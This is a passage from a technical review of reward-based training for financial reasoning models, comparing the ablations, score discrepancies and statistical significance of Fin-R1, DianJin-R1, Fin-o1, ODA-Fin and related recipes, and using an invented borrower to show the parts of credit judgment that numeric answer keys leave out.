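The classifier may perform worse on a new collection than these figures suggest. If half of the validation questions were checkable, as in the balanced validation sets for the other two classifiers, it would wrongly accept about 1.9% of unsuitable questions. At that rate, about 16% of the questions it accepts would be unsuitable in a collection where only one question in ten is checkable. The classifier also reads only the question, so it can't detect a reference answer that is wrong or in an unexpected unit.

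The context classifier cut the Finance-Instruct-500K data from 68,312 examples to 20,764, because many questions referred to a missing table or an earlier part of a conversation. Hayrapetyan and colleagues warn that training on such questions teaches a model to invent what is missing. Removing them is sensible when the answer key has an answer for every question, but it also removes the cases in which an analyst should ask for more information.

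Their fine-tuning data came from three collections:

- 329,828 questions that a model generated from textbooks for the CFA exams;
- 44,652 long solutions from a general reasoning collection;
- 4,475 examples from Finance-Instruct-500K.

The textbook questions included no reasoning, so Kimi K2.6 answered 40,000 of them without seeing the model-written answer keys. GPT-5.5 found 32,000 of the answers consistent with the keys. For the other 8,000, Kimi's answer or the key may have been wrong or incomplete.

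Ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture made models lose some of their existing financial knowledge. Hayrapetyan and colleagues countered this with self-distillation, which also trains the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of the original. This matching made up 80% of the training objective, and imitating the new examples made up the rest. They also tried averaging the parameters of the fine-tuned and original models.

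Two separate experiments used GRPO with eight responses per question. The first started from a self-distilled version of Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters and used questions that it had got wrong at least three times out of four. The model GLM-5.2 judged the answers and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The second trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them first, and used rule-based rewards on questions that the classifier had accepted.

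### Where the recipes differ

The table covers the final version of each recipe. "Teacher" means the stronger model that wrote the worked solutions.

| Model | Starting model | Fine-tuning examples | Questions for the rewards | What checks the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 60,091 | objective questions, including some the teacher got wrong | Qwen2.5-Max | 1 for format, 1 for the answer |
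| DianJin-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | 38,368 | 4,096 Chinese multiple-choice questions | exact match | 1 for format, 1 for the answer |
| Fin-o1 | Qwen3 8B and 14B | 7,686 | 1,500 from seven datasets | GPT-4o | 1 for the answer, 1 for logic, 0.1 for format, 1 more for a right answer on a long document |
| Agentar-Fin-R1 | Qwen3 8B and 32B | about 300,000 | difficult tasks | not stated | no formula given |
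| ODA-Fin | Qwen3 8B | about 318,000 | about 12,000 with answers under 16 tokens | CompassVerifier-7B | format score × 1 if right, × 0.5 if wrong |
| Hayrapetyan and colleagues, hard questions | Gemma 4 12B | mixture of the three collections | missed in at least three of four attempts | GLM-5.2 | 1 or 0 |
| Hayrapetyan and colleagues, checkable questions | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | none | accepted by the classifier | rules | rule-based score |

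Only DianJin-R1 and the last recipe score answers with fixed rules. Most of the others use a model judge even for short answers. Hayrapetyan and colleagues instead restrict the questions to those that simple rules can score, because rule-based rewards on unsuitable questions can reinforce format instead of correctness. Their argument is convincing for numeric questions but applies less well to explanations and compliance decisions, where a strict rule would leave little to train on.

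The recipes also differ in how they handle questions that the teacher can't answer. By training on these questions, the model may learn something its teacher couldn't show it, but a larger share of the answer keys will be wrong. Cao and colleagues' approach seems safer for numeric data because the teacher has already matched most of the keys, and the questions are still hard for the model in training. However, the model practises on questions whose solutions it has already studied, so some of its improvement may come from better recall.

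These projects share models and data, so they are not independent tests of the same idea. DeepSeek-R1 generated solutions for both Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, and Cao and colleagues included the DianJin-R1 and Agentar data in their own. *QuantEval* (2026) describes another model, built from DianJin-R1-7B and trained on samples from FinQA and the DianJin-R1 and Agentar datasets. An error or recurring pattern in one dataset can therefore spread to several models.

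Some developers don't use stored answers. *FormaFin* trains small models to translate the rules in loan agreements into logical formulas, and a solver computes the reward from the numerical limits in those rules. If a rule caps debt at four times earnings, a correct formula should accept a ratio of 3.9 and reject 4.1. This checks whether the model understood the rule, which matching a single number can't do.

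In FinWorld, Zhang and colleagues use GRPO first on financial questions and then in a real or simulated market, where the model decides whether to buy, hold or sell. In the market stage, the reward depends on raw or risk-adjusted trading returns. This comes closer to rewarding a financial decision, but returns are a noisy measure of judgment because a reckless trade can earn more than a careful one.

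## How much of the reported gain comes from the reward

Developers who fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then train it with rewards usually advertise the combined improvement. Fin-R1's FinQA score, for example, rose from 60.0% to 76.0%. An ablation, which tests the model with one part of the training left out, can show which stage produced the gain. In the ablations of Fin-R1, DianJin-R1 and Fin-o1, fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain on FinQA. The reward stage changed the score by three points or less, and sometimes lowered it. On a test of about 1,000 questions, a change of that size can easily be due to chance.

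### Scores after each stage

| Model and test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After the reward stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1, FinQA | 60.0% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Fin-R1, ConvFinQA | 66.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Fin-R1, Ant-Finance | 85.0% | 76.0% | 81.0% |
| DianJin-R1-7B, FinQA | 66.70% | 80.28% | 77.72% |
| DianJin-R1-7B, CFLUE exam questions | 69.37% | 75.48% | 80.32% |
| Fin-o1-8B, FinQA | 62.11% | 71.78% | 73.03% |
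| Fin-o1-8B, average of four tests | 52.28% | 58.58% | 59.95% |

Fine-tuning produced 13 of the 16 points Fin-R1 gained on FinQA. Liu and colleagues also ran GRPO on the starting model without fine-tuning it first. That version scored only 62.1% on FinQA, and some of its responses were incoherent. They call the gains from GRPO alone modest, but on ConvFinQA this version scored 76.3%, 10.3 points above the starting model. After fine-tuning, GRPO added only 4.0 points on ConvFinQA. The two stages evidently correct some of the same errors, so how much of the gain comes from the reward depends on what the model has already learned.

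The errors that remain after fine-tuning can be small slips. In one example, the fine-tuned version correctly calculated a price-earnings ratio of 10 but then gave its answer as 100, an error that a reward on the final answer penalises.

On Ant-Finance, a set of simpler business and compliance questions, fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 9 points. The reward stage recovered 5 of them, so Fin-R1 ended 4 points below the model it started from. Comparing Fin-R1 only with the fine-tuned version would make the 5 recovered points look like a new skill.

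DianJin-R1-7B, whose accuracy reward depended only on option letters in Chinese exam questions, gained 4.84 points on the exam and lost 2.56 on FinQA. Zhu and colleagues suspect the loss is due to language, because FinQA is in English, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. The same reward stage raised scores on two English tests, from 74.87% to 76.60% on MATH-500 and from 34.85% to 37.54% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These tests have only 500 and 198 questions, so the rises could be chance. A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence: training on the Chinese exam questions alone raised FinQA from 66.70% to 71.65%, so Chinese data doesn't necessarily hurt performance on English questions.

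Forgetting seems a more likely explanation. When Zhu and colleagues added FinQA examples to the Chinese exam data, the FinQA score rose by another 9.2 points, to 80.85%. Much of the model's score therefore came from practice on FinQA itself, perhaps including its conventions for units and rounding. The reward stage then trained the model for five passes on questions that gave it no such practice. Those questions averaged 132 tokens, compared with 1,048 for the FinQA training questions. A rough calculation was often enough to pick an option, so the reward did not encourage the model to search a long page or calculate precisely.

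A developer could test whether language or answer format is the problem by training one copy of the model on English option-letter questions and another on Chinese questions with numeric answers. The first copy should keep its FinQA score if the problem is language, and the second should keep its score if the problem is answer format.

For Fin-o1-8B, GRPO added 1.37 points to the four-test average, compared with 6.30 from fine-tuning. PPO raised the FinQA score by only 0.27 points and lowered the average to 58.10%, while DPO lowered the average to 54.49%. Qian and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives reliable gains and the other two methods don't. But GRPO also used a richer reward than PPO, which rewarded only the answer.

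### Could the changes be chance?

A test score is an estimate from a limited set of questions. Its standard error measures how much it would typically vary if the developer drew a different set. If two versions of a model score p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For Fin-R1's reward stage, tested on a sample of 1,000 FinQA questions, this gives

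√(0.73 × 0.27/1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24/1,000) ≈ 0.0195

The gain of 3.0 points is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. If the reward stage had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in eight. DianJin-R1-7B's drop on FinQA is equally uncertain.

| Change in the reward stage | Questions | Change in points | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
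|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1, FinQA | 1,000 | +3.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| DianJin-R1-7B, FinQA | 1,147 | −2.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| DianJin-R1-7B, CFLUE | 3,864 | +4.8 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Fin-o1-8B with GRPO, four-test average | 1,590 | +1.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Fin-o1-8B with DPO, four-test average | 1,590 | −4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Researchers commonly take a change seriously when it exceeds about two standard errors. Only the exam gain meets that threshold here, though Fin-R1's 13-point gain from fine-tuning would too, at 6.2 standard errors.

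The Fin-o1 average is especially noisy because three of its four tests have only 300, 100 and 90 questions, yet each counts as much as FinQA, which has 1,100. One question on the smallest test moves the average by 0.28 points, so five more correct answers there would match GRPO's whole advantage over fine-tuning. The ranking of GRPO, PPO and DPO may be right, but these results only weakly support it.

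Fin-R1's FinQA result is inconclusive on its own, but its other tests strengthen the evidence for a gain from GRPO. Adding GRPO after fine-tuning raised scores on all four tests with fixed answers by 3.0 to 5.0 points. If each test had 1,000 questions, the average rise of 3.75 points would be about 4 standard errors, and the choice of test questions would be a poor explanation for it.

The calculation above also ignores something useful. Both versions of a model normally answer the same questions, so a paired test can compare them question by question. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Let b be the number that only the later version gets right and c the number that only the earlier version gets right. McNemar's test uses

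z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

For Fin-R1 on FinQA, b − c is 30, but the evidence depends heavily on b + c. The table shows three possibilities.

| Questions that only one version gets right | Newly right (b) | Newly wrong (c) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380, as expected if the versions were independent | 205 | 175 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 115 | 85 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 65 | 35 | 3.0 |

Two versions from the same training run probably agree on most questions, so the difference between them could well be significant in a paired test. DianJin-R1-7B's drop in score could also be significant, and would pass the usual threshold if the versions disagreed on fewer than about 225 of the 1,147 questions. The scores alone are not enough to check this, but a record of which questions each version answered correctly would be.

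*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares GRPO, SFT and DPO as ways to make models rely on a supplied text, and uses this test throughout. It also runs an equivalence test across four training runs with different random seeds, which checks whether an effect is reliably smaller than a margin of 4.4 points. This matters because a non-significant result from a small test doesn't show that the reward did nothing.

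A paired test still applies only to the two models it compares. Another training run with the same recipe would sample different responses and produce a somewhat different model, and measuring that variation requires repeating the training.

### One test, several scores

The same model also gets very different FinQA scores in different papers. In the table, each column comes from one paper.

| Model | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
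|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.0% | 66.7% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 72.0% | 79.5% | 73.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 79.8% | 65.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | – | – | 62.1% | 72.2% |
| Fin-R1 | 76.0% | – | 58.7% | 67.7% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | – | 77.7% | 60.2% | 67.2% |

The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025), on another family of financial models, gives DianJin-R1-7B only 56.7%, which is 21 points less than its developers reported.

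The columns don't differ by a constant amount. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 1.1 points higher in the third column than in the first, while Fin-R1 scores 17.3 points lower. The measured gains from training also differ, which is a bigger problem for judging a training recipe. Fin-R1 beats its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 16.0 points in its own paper, but by 3.4 in Qian and colleagues' tests and 3.1 in Cao and colleagues'. DianJin-R1-7B's lead over the same starting model shrinks from 11.0 points to 4.8 and 2.6.

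The choice of questions can explain only a little of the 11.3-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qian and colleagues list 1,100 FinQA questions and Zhu and colleagues list 1,147, so their tests should be nearly the same. Even if the two sets were unrelated samples, the gap would be more than five standard errors.

Prompts and length limits probably matter more. Zhu and colleagues tell the model to think step by step and put its answer in a box, while Qian and colleagues only tell it to answer from the context in their FinQA prompt. Qian and colleagues also limited responses from the open models of up to 72 billion parameters to 1,024 tokens. The reasoning in DianJin-R1's FinQA training examples averages 1,577 tokens, so many of its responses would be cut off before reaching an answer. The limit may also have lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, the starting model for Fin-o1-8B. If so, part of Fin-o1's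 gain from fine-tuning came from learning to finish within the limit.

The papers also use different graders. Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues use language models to compare the answers under rules that accept rounding. Qian and colleagues extract a number from the response and compare it with the key, and Cao and colleagues use CompassVerifier-7B, a small checking model. When Liu and colleagues rearranged a judge's prompt and added the question to it, the judge's error rate rose by 9 points, so the choice of grader could shift a score noticeably.

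A developer could measure the grader's effect by scoring one saved set of responses with every paper's grader. They could then measure the effect of prompts and length limits by rerunning the model under each paper's settings. Until someone does this, readers can learn very little about training by comparing scores from different papers.

The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* credits reinforcement learning for its 70-billion-parameter model's FinQA score of 77.1%, compared with 65.5% for DeepSeek-R1. But these are different models with different training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Zhu and colleagues report a score of 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which would put it ahead of the QianfanHuijin model.

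### Later ablations

Most of the gain Cao and colleagues report for ODA-Fin came from the reward stage rather than fine-tuning, the reverse of the usual pattern. Across nine financial tests, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 71.5% to 72.1%, and the reward stage raised it to 74.6%, adding 2.5 of the 3.1 points gained. On FinQA, fine-tuning lowered the score from 72.2% to 69.8%, and the reward stage then raised it to 73.3%, so 2.4 of the 3.5 points it added only made up for the loss.

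The starting model probably explains much of the difference from Fin-R1. Fine-tuning on the same 318,000 examples raised the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's FinQA score from 64.6% to 68.4%. Qwen3-8B could already reason well, so it had less to gain from training on worked solutions.

In ODA-Fin, CompassVerifier-7B both gave the rewards and graded the three numeric tests, so the model could have learned to write answers that this particular grader accepts. But Cao and colleagues also trained a version with rule-based rewards, and it improved by 2.3 points on FinQA and 1.9 each on TAT-QA and ConvFinQA. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on using the same model for rewards and grading.

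The rule-based version's training answers were at most one token long, so they were option letters, labels or very short numbers. The model still got better at numeric questions, which suggests that the reward improved general habits, such as reading the question carefully or finishing with a clear answer, more than calculation. DianJin-R1-7B got worse after training on option letters, which is evidence against this explanation, though ODA-Fin's questions came from many more sources.

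In this setup, applying GRPO directly to Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning it first lowered its TAT-QA score from 87.1% to 82.9% and its nine-test average from 71.5% to 68.4%. Hayrapetyan and colleagues, using questions they had selected for rule-based checking, instead gained 3.0 points on each of two small models, but each gain is only about 1.2 standard errors on their 778-question test.

Applying GRPO to Gemma 4 after self-distilled fine-tuning raised the score from 79.18% to 79.56%, a gain of three correct answers. For a different fine-tuned model, the paper reports 72.0% in its table and 73.14% in its text, a discrepancy three times as large as that gain.

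Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Post-Training for Industry-Specialized Reasoning in Small Language Models*, got a larger improvement without GRPO. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to FinQA training questions, which raised its test score from 71.05% to 74.98%. They then had the fine-tuned model answer each training question 20 times, paired its right answers with its wrong ones and trained on the pairs with DPO, which raised the score to 78.64%. The DPO training signal still comes from checking the model's own answers against a key, but the method isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense because the model doesn't produce new answers as it improves.

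The effect of DPO depended heavily on the source of the pairs. When other models supplied both the right and the wrong answers, DPO added at most half a point. When DeepSeek-R1 supplied the right answers and a much weaker model the wrong ones, the score fell to 69.66%. This may explain why DPO failed for Fin-o1, whose pairs came from GPT-4o. However, Cai and colleagues compared several sets of pairs on the test questions, which favours sets that scored well by chance.

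Even fine-tuning on answers without reasoning raised Qwen3-4B to 72.71%. Qian and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B from 62.11% to 66.55% the same way. Part of the gain on FinQA may therefore come from learning what its answers look like.

### The case for a real effect

The financial results suggest that checking a model's own answers helps a little. After fine-tuning, the FinQA score changed by +3.0 points for Fin-R1, −2.6 for DianJin-R1-7B, +1.3 for Fin-o1-8B, +3.5 for ODA-Fin and +3.7 for Cai and colleagues' model. The average change is +1.8 points, about two standard errors above zero. Excluding DianJin-R1-7B, whose rewards involved no questions like FinQA's, it is +2.9 points, or about three standard errors. These figures are rough because the tests share questions, and developers have little reason to publish a model whose last training stage made it worse.

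The gain could come simply from the extra training in the later stage. *Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* is a good control for this. The model answers the training questions, and the developer keeps only the right answers and uses ordinary fine-tuning to train the model to imitate them. This method uses the same questions and answer key as GRPO, but the model never learns from its wrong answers.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning outside finance, using repeated training runs and paired intervals. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on the test, even when it sampled no more responses. With easy training questions, its lead was 8.4 points on the test and 8.3 on problems of a different kind. One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning barely changed the model's accuracy. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally,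 but didn't enlarge the set of problems it could ever solve. That reliability is still valuable in finance, where an analyst needs the right growth rate on the first attempt.

*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compared rewarding correct answers with fine-tuning on synthetic explanations, using tasks that require inferring the best explanation for some evidence. The reward did better on every test for one model and on 9 of 11 for another. *EviDARL* (2026) is closer to FinQA because its questions require finding evidence in several tables. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 57.28% to 67.80% on one test and from 79.40% to 88.40% on another. These gains are far larger than those on FinQA, but the training also targets the choice of evidence, so they are less informative about the effect of a reward on the final number.

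In *VeriLogic* (2026), random rewards produced about 70% of the gain that GRPO achieved with meaningful rewards on logic problems. The paper's version of Qwen3-8B scored 90.00% before reward training, 92.70% after GRPO, and 91.94% with random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer. The cause could be more consistent formatting or a stronger preference for answers that the model already favoured. A financial ablation that compares only the scores before and after GRPO would not separate these effects from the effect of the answer key.

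### Controls for a new training run

The table lists comparisons that would let a developer attribute a gain to the reward with more confidence.

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| test the starting model, the fine-tuned model and the final model with one prompt and one grader | the reward stage only repaired damage from fine-tuning |
| apply rejection-sampling fine-tuning to the same questions | the model needed more practice, not a reward |
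| reward only the format | the model learned where to put its answer |
| give random rewards | GRPO changed the model without using the answer key |
| grade with a checker that gave no rewards | the model learned to please its grader |
| raise the length limit and count unfinished responses | the model learned to answer more briefly |
| repeat the training with at least three seeds | one run was lucky |

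All training runs should start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same questions. The developer should use a separate validation set to choose when to stop training, because picking whichever of many versions does best on the test questions inflates the score. *Is it RL or Data?* also flags runs in which more than 5% of the responses are cut off, a useful check for models that reason at length.

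The test set has to be large enough to detect the gain the developer expects. An unpaired comparison needs about 3,300 questions to detect a true gain of 3 points four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. If the two versions' results differ on only 10% of the questions, a paired test needs about 870, and FinQA's test set has that many.

A developer can regrade saved responses and run a paired test without training anything. The random-reward, format-reward and rejection-sampling controls each need another training run, and repeating the training with three seeds needs at least two more. If the developer can do only one extra run, rejection-sampling fine-tuning is probably the best choice. It uses the same answer key as GRPO and less compute, so if it matches GRPO's score, the developer can also drop GRPO.

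## Parts of financial judgment that a numeric key leaves out

Even if a gain remains after all of these controls, it shows only that the model matches the answer key more often. Whether the model has become a better analyst depends on how much of an analyst's work the key covers.

Harwell Components, an invented company that makes machine parts, wants to borrow $60 million from a bank, mainly to repay a bond that is due in eight months. Its accounts show the following, in millions of dollars.

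| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| revenue | 400 | 480 |
| receivables (what customers still owe) | 80 | 128 |
| net profit | 24 | 30 |
| part of net profit from selling a warehouse | 0 | 12 |
| cash flow from operations | 22 | −6 |
| cash at year end | 50 | 35 |

Harwell owes 70 on the bond, 20 on other borrowings due within a year and 55 on a long-term bank loan. It also has lease liabilities of 25.

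The left column below lists questions that a dataset like FinQA would include, and the right column lists questions that a credit analyst at the bank has to settle.

| Question with a numeric key | Key | Question for the credit analyst |
|---|---|---|
| How much did revenue grow? | 20% | Did demand rise, or did Harwell win sales by letting customers pay later? |
| How much did receivables grow? | 60% | Will these customers pay, and will they pay before the bond falls due? |
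| How much did net profit grow? | 25% | How much of the profit will recur? |
| By how much does borrowing due within a year exceed cash? | $55 million | Will anyone refinance it, and on what terms? |

A model could match all four keys and still have no idea whether the bank should lend.

*FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a very similar case built by financial experts. Ruiheng New Materials asks for a credit line of 120 million yuan. Its revenue has risen 25% and its receivables 75%, one-off gains make up 38% of its net profit, and its operations used 80 million yuan in cash. In their reference answer, the experts rate the company a "concern" and propose 60 million yuan for one year, with collateral and payment in stages. Other recommendations earn credit if the figures support them and they address the main risks. A numeric key of 60 million would reject a well-argued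 proposal of 50 million and accept one of 60 million without collateral.

### Deciding what to calculate

Cash flow from operations is a better guide to whether Harwell can repay its debt than growth in net profit, which includes the warehouse sale and doesn't reflect whether invoices have been paid. FinQA's questions usually name the measure, so the model doesn't have to choose. A numeric key could test this choice if the question gave only the purpose. For example, the question could ask how much money the business generated towards repaying its debt, with the cash flow from operations, −6, as the key. But this works only where experts would pick the same measure. To judge whether Harwell is creditworthy, one analyst might start from cash flow and another from the amount due within a year, so no single number could be the key for both.

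The choice of definition matters just as much. Suppose Harwell's existing bank loan limits debt to 3.0 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). EBITDA is 50 without the pre-tax warehouse gain of 16 and 66 with it. The last column shows how far EBITDA could fall before Harwell broke the limit.

| Debt | EBITDA | Ratio | Within the limit? | Earnings cushion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
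| 145, without leases | 66, with the gain | 2.20 | yes | 26.8% |
| 170, with leases | 66, with the gain | 2.58 | yes | 14.1% |
| 145, without leases | 50, without the gain | 2.90 | yes | 3.3% |
| 170, with leases | 50, without the gain | 3.40 | no | −13.3% |

The same accounts can show a comfortable margin or a breach, depending on how two terms are defined. If a dataset question asked only for the ratio of debt to EBITDA, the answer key would hold one of these four numbers, and the grader would mark the other three wrong.

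*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* corrected a question that asked for a company's "total debt", although the filing listed short-term borrowings, current maturities, long-term debt and lease liabilities separately. The annotator had picked one combination without saying which. The first attempt at a correction asked for "all debt plus all lease liabilities". That settled whether to include leases, but not whether to include another $41 million of short-term borrowings disclosed in a note to the accounts. The final version lists the balance-sheet lines to add up, which makes the question fair but means it no longer tests whether a model can choose a definition.

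A checker can preserve the choice of definition by storing several answers. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) generates marking schemes with a separate accepted value for each reasonable definition. A response passes if it follows one definition consistently and fails if it mixes them. For Harwell, 2.90 and 3.40 could both earn the reward if the response said what it had included. If the prompt contained the loan agreement, a single key would be enough, because the agreement would settle the definition. The usual numeric datasets neither store several answers nor supply a document that settles the definition, although numeric keys are compatible with both.

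Materiality is harder to put in a key. Accountants call an item material if omitting or misstating it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. A $2 million error is only 0.4% of Harwell's revenue, but if it lowered EBITDA from $50 million to $48 million, the ratio in the third row would rise from 2.90 to 3.02 and Harwell would be in breach. The same error would hardly matter to a customer deciding whether to order parts. Lee and colleagues point out that financial institutions also have their own definitions of materiality, permitted evidence and risk. A key can therefore store one institution's answer for one decision, but not an answer that holds for everyone.

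The quality of earnings is roughly how much of the reported profit the business can repeat and collect in cash. Without the warehouse, Harwell's profit fell from 24 to 18, a decline of 25% instead of a rise of 25%. Year-end receivables rose from 73 days of sales to 97. A numeric key could store any of these figures, but not why receivables rose. The accounts above are consistent with either one large order in December, which would be harmless, or looser payment terms for weak customers, which would not.

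The marking scheme that Deng and colleagues' experts wrote gives up to 5 points for earnings quality. A full score requires three measures (cash collected from sales, cash flow relative to profit, and the recurring share of profit) and an interpretation of them. A response that lists the measures without interpreting them gets 1 point.

### Deciding what the figures support

Harwell's accounts don't show how old the unpaid invoices are, whether one customer owes most of the money, or whether another bank has promised a credit line. An analyst would ask for all of this before recommending a loan. Questions in FinQA and similar datasets are meant to be answerable from the page, but a dataset could easily include questions with the key "not enough information".

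Evidence can also conflict. Harwell's managers might attribute the rise in receivables to fast growth, while the auditor points to slow collection. A numeric answer can't show how an analyst weighed the two explanations, and careful analysts may reach different conclusions. Lee and colleagues separate what sources or calculations can decide from what allows more than one well-supported conclusion. For the latter, they divide the points between the conclusion itself and the evidence and reasoning for it.

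Uncertainty seems equally unsuited to a key, since 2.90 says nothing about how sure the model is. But developers can reward honest probabilities if they know what eventually happened. Suppose a model gives a probability p that a borrower will default, and its penalty is (p − 1)² if the borrower defaults and p² otherwise. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

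The expected penalty is smallest when p = q. If the true risk is 20%, a model that says 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. So numeric keys can reward calibrated forecasts over many loans, although a bank learns the outcome only for loans it made. For any single loan, the outcome is weak evidence of how good the analysis was. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess may turn out to be right and a well-supported forecast may turn out to be wrong.

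Advice also has to suit the person who receives it. A bank with good collateral might lend to Harwell for a year. A supplier who gets paid within 30 days faces little risk from a bond due in eight months, while a retired investor who lives on the income should probably avoid Harwell's next bond. If the question describes the client, a key can store firm limits, such as the largest permitted holding, but not how much risk the client is willing to bear, which an adviser has to find out by talking to them.

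Finally, an analyst sometimes has to decline to give a recommendation. Current datasets leave this out, although a key can store a refusal as easily as a number.

### The case for numeric rewards

One could accept most of this and still defend numeric rewards. Finding the right figures and formula takes some knowledge of finance, which may be why professionals did much better than crowd workers on FinQA. Judgment also requires calculation, since assessing Harwell's recurring profit means first subtracting 12 from 30.

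Small models still have trouble with calculation. *FormaFin* tested a 7-billion-parameter model on borrowers that had broken a loan condition. The model reported the breach in 76% of these cases but correctly calculated the earnings shortfall in only 5%. Better calculation would help such a model more than almost anything else. Trainee accountants also work through many exercises with one right answer before they advise clients.

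The more ambitious claim is that developers can turn judgments into checkable items. A question could ask how much of Harwell's profit is likely to recur, with $18 million as the correct answer. A model that overlooked the warehouse would answer $30 million and receive no reward. This item trains a real choice because the question leaves it open, the wrong choice leads to a different number, and most analysts would agree on the right one. Many FinQA questions could probably be rewritten this way with modest effort.

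This is a strong argument that a key could cover several of these parts of judgment, though nobody has written one that does. It is weaker where analysts disagree or the right response isn't a number. Researchers have tried four ways to extend checks to such cases.

### Questions with something left out

The simplest extension is to include questions that have no answer. *RealFin* started from 1,178 exam-style questions in English and Chinese, and two annotators with a background in finance made 842 incomplete versions. They removed conditions of four kinds:

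- economic assumptions, such as the level of interest rates;
- the model or method that connects the inputs to the answer, such as a depreciation method;
- constraints, such as limits in a loan agreement;
- the applicable rulebook, such as which accounting standards apply.

The incomplete questions kept their old answer keys. In a further test, the researchers replaced the old correct option with "none of the above" and, for some models, also checked whether the explanation named the missing condition. The table gives results for the English questions.

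| Model | Complete questions | Incomplete, old key | "None of the above" chosen | Missing condition named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.6% | 89.0% | 68.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6% | 86.3% | 56.9% | – |
| Fin-R1 | 54.1% | 83.7% | 84.5% | 42.5% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 73.0% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 20.7% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 58.5% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 8.4% |

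All six models scored higher after the annotators removed necessary information. *RealFin* attributes this to lucky assumptions, where a model fills the gap with the usual textbook condition and the old key happens to depend on the same condition. A reward based on such keys would train models to make unsupported assumptions.

Some of the incomplete questions may also just be easier. One published example asks at what level a partnership must pay tax for its income to "pass through" to the partners. The stored answer, the individual partner, seems right without any further condition.

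There are also two reasons to be cautious about the "none of the above" results. That option was correct in every question of the test, so a model could score well by preferring it. And three of the four models with a figure in the last column had the same score as with the old key, to one decimal place, which would be a strange coincidence if the correct option differed between the two tests.

As the last column shows, Fin-R1 named the missing condition in 42.5% of cases, more than any other model tested this way, including some far larger ones. *RealFin* attributes this to a design that checks conditions before choosing an answer, but Fin-R1's published training recipe contains no such step and rewards only the format and a match with the key. Training on keys evidently doesn't rule out this skill, but nobody can tell whether it helped without testing Fin-R1's starting model.

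Ordinary numeric rewards are likely to discourage refusals. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 for a right number and 1 for a refusal when the question has no answer. Let u be the probability that the question has no answer, and a the probability that the model's number would match the key. The expected reward is u for refusing and a for answering, so refusing is better only if u is greater than a. In FinQA every question has a key, so u is zero and even a guess with a 5% chance of matching has a higher expected reward than a refusal. Adding unanswerable questions makes refusal worthwhile when the model has good reason to suspect that something is missing.

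Unanswerable questions also need careful keys. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* has 208 of them, about a fifth of the total. In the original version, 14 questions labelled unanswerable did have an answer in the document. The revision also distinguishes "none" from "not answerable". It accepts "none" if the document contains the place where the item would appear and the item is verifiably absent from it. For example, "none" would be a fair answer to how much of Harwell's debt falls due in 2029 if a table of the debt showed a dash for that year, but not if the table stopped at 2028.

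The revised test accepts only a clean refusal, so a response that declines and then offers the nearest figure counts as an answer. This prevents a model from earning the reward by hedging, but it would also penalise a good analyst. If an analyst is asked for Harwell's ratio without the loan agreement, the most useful reply is that the ratio is 2.90 without leases and the gain, or 3.40 if leases count, and that which one applies depends on the agreement.

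### Loan conditions checked by a solver

*FormaFin* rewards a model for translating loan conditions into formulas that pass a solver's tests. For Harwell's limit of 3.0, the solver would test a formula at ratios of 2.94, 3.00 and 3.06, which are the limit and 2% either side of it. A formula that the solver can parse gets a reward of 0.3 plus 0.7 times the share of tests it passes. If the agreement allows "not more than 3.0" and the model writes "less than 3.0", the formula fails only the test at 3.00 and gets about 0.77.

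These tests worked better as a reward than a language model's judgment of the formulas. On 143 real loan clauses with constructed borrower figures, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 94.8% accuracy when trained with the tests and 91.4% when trained with the language model as judge.

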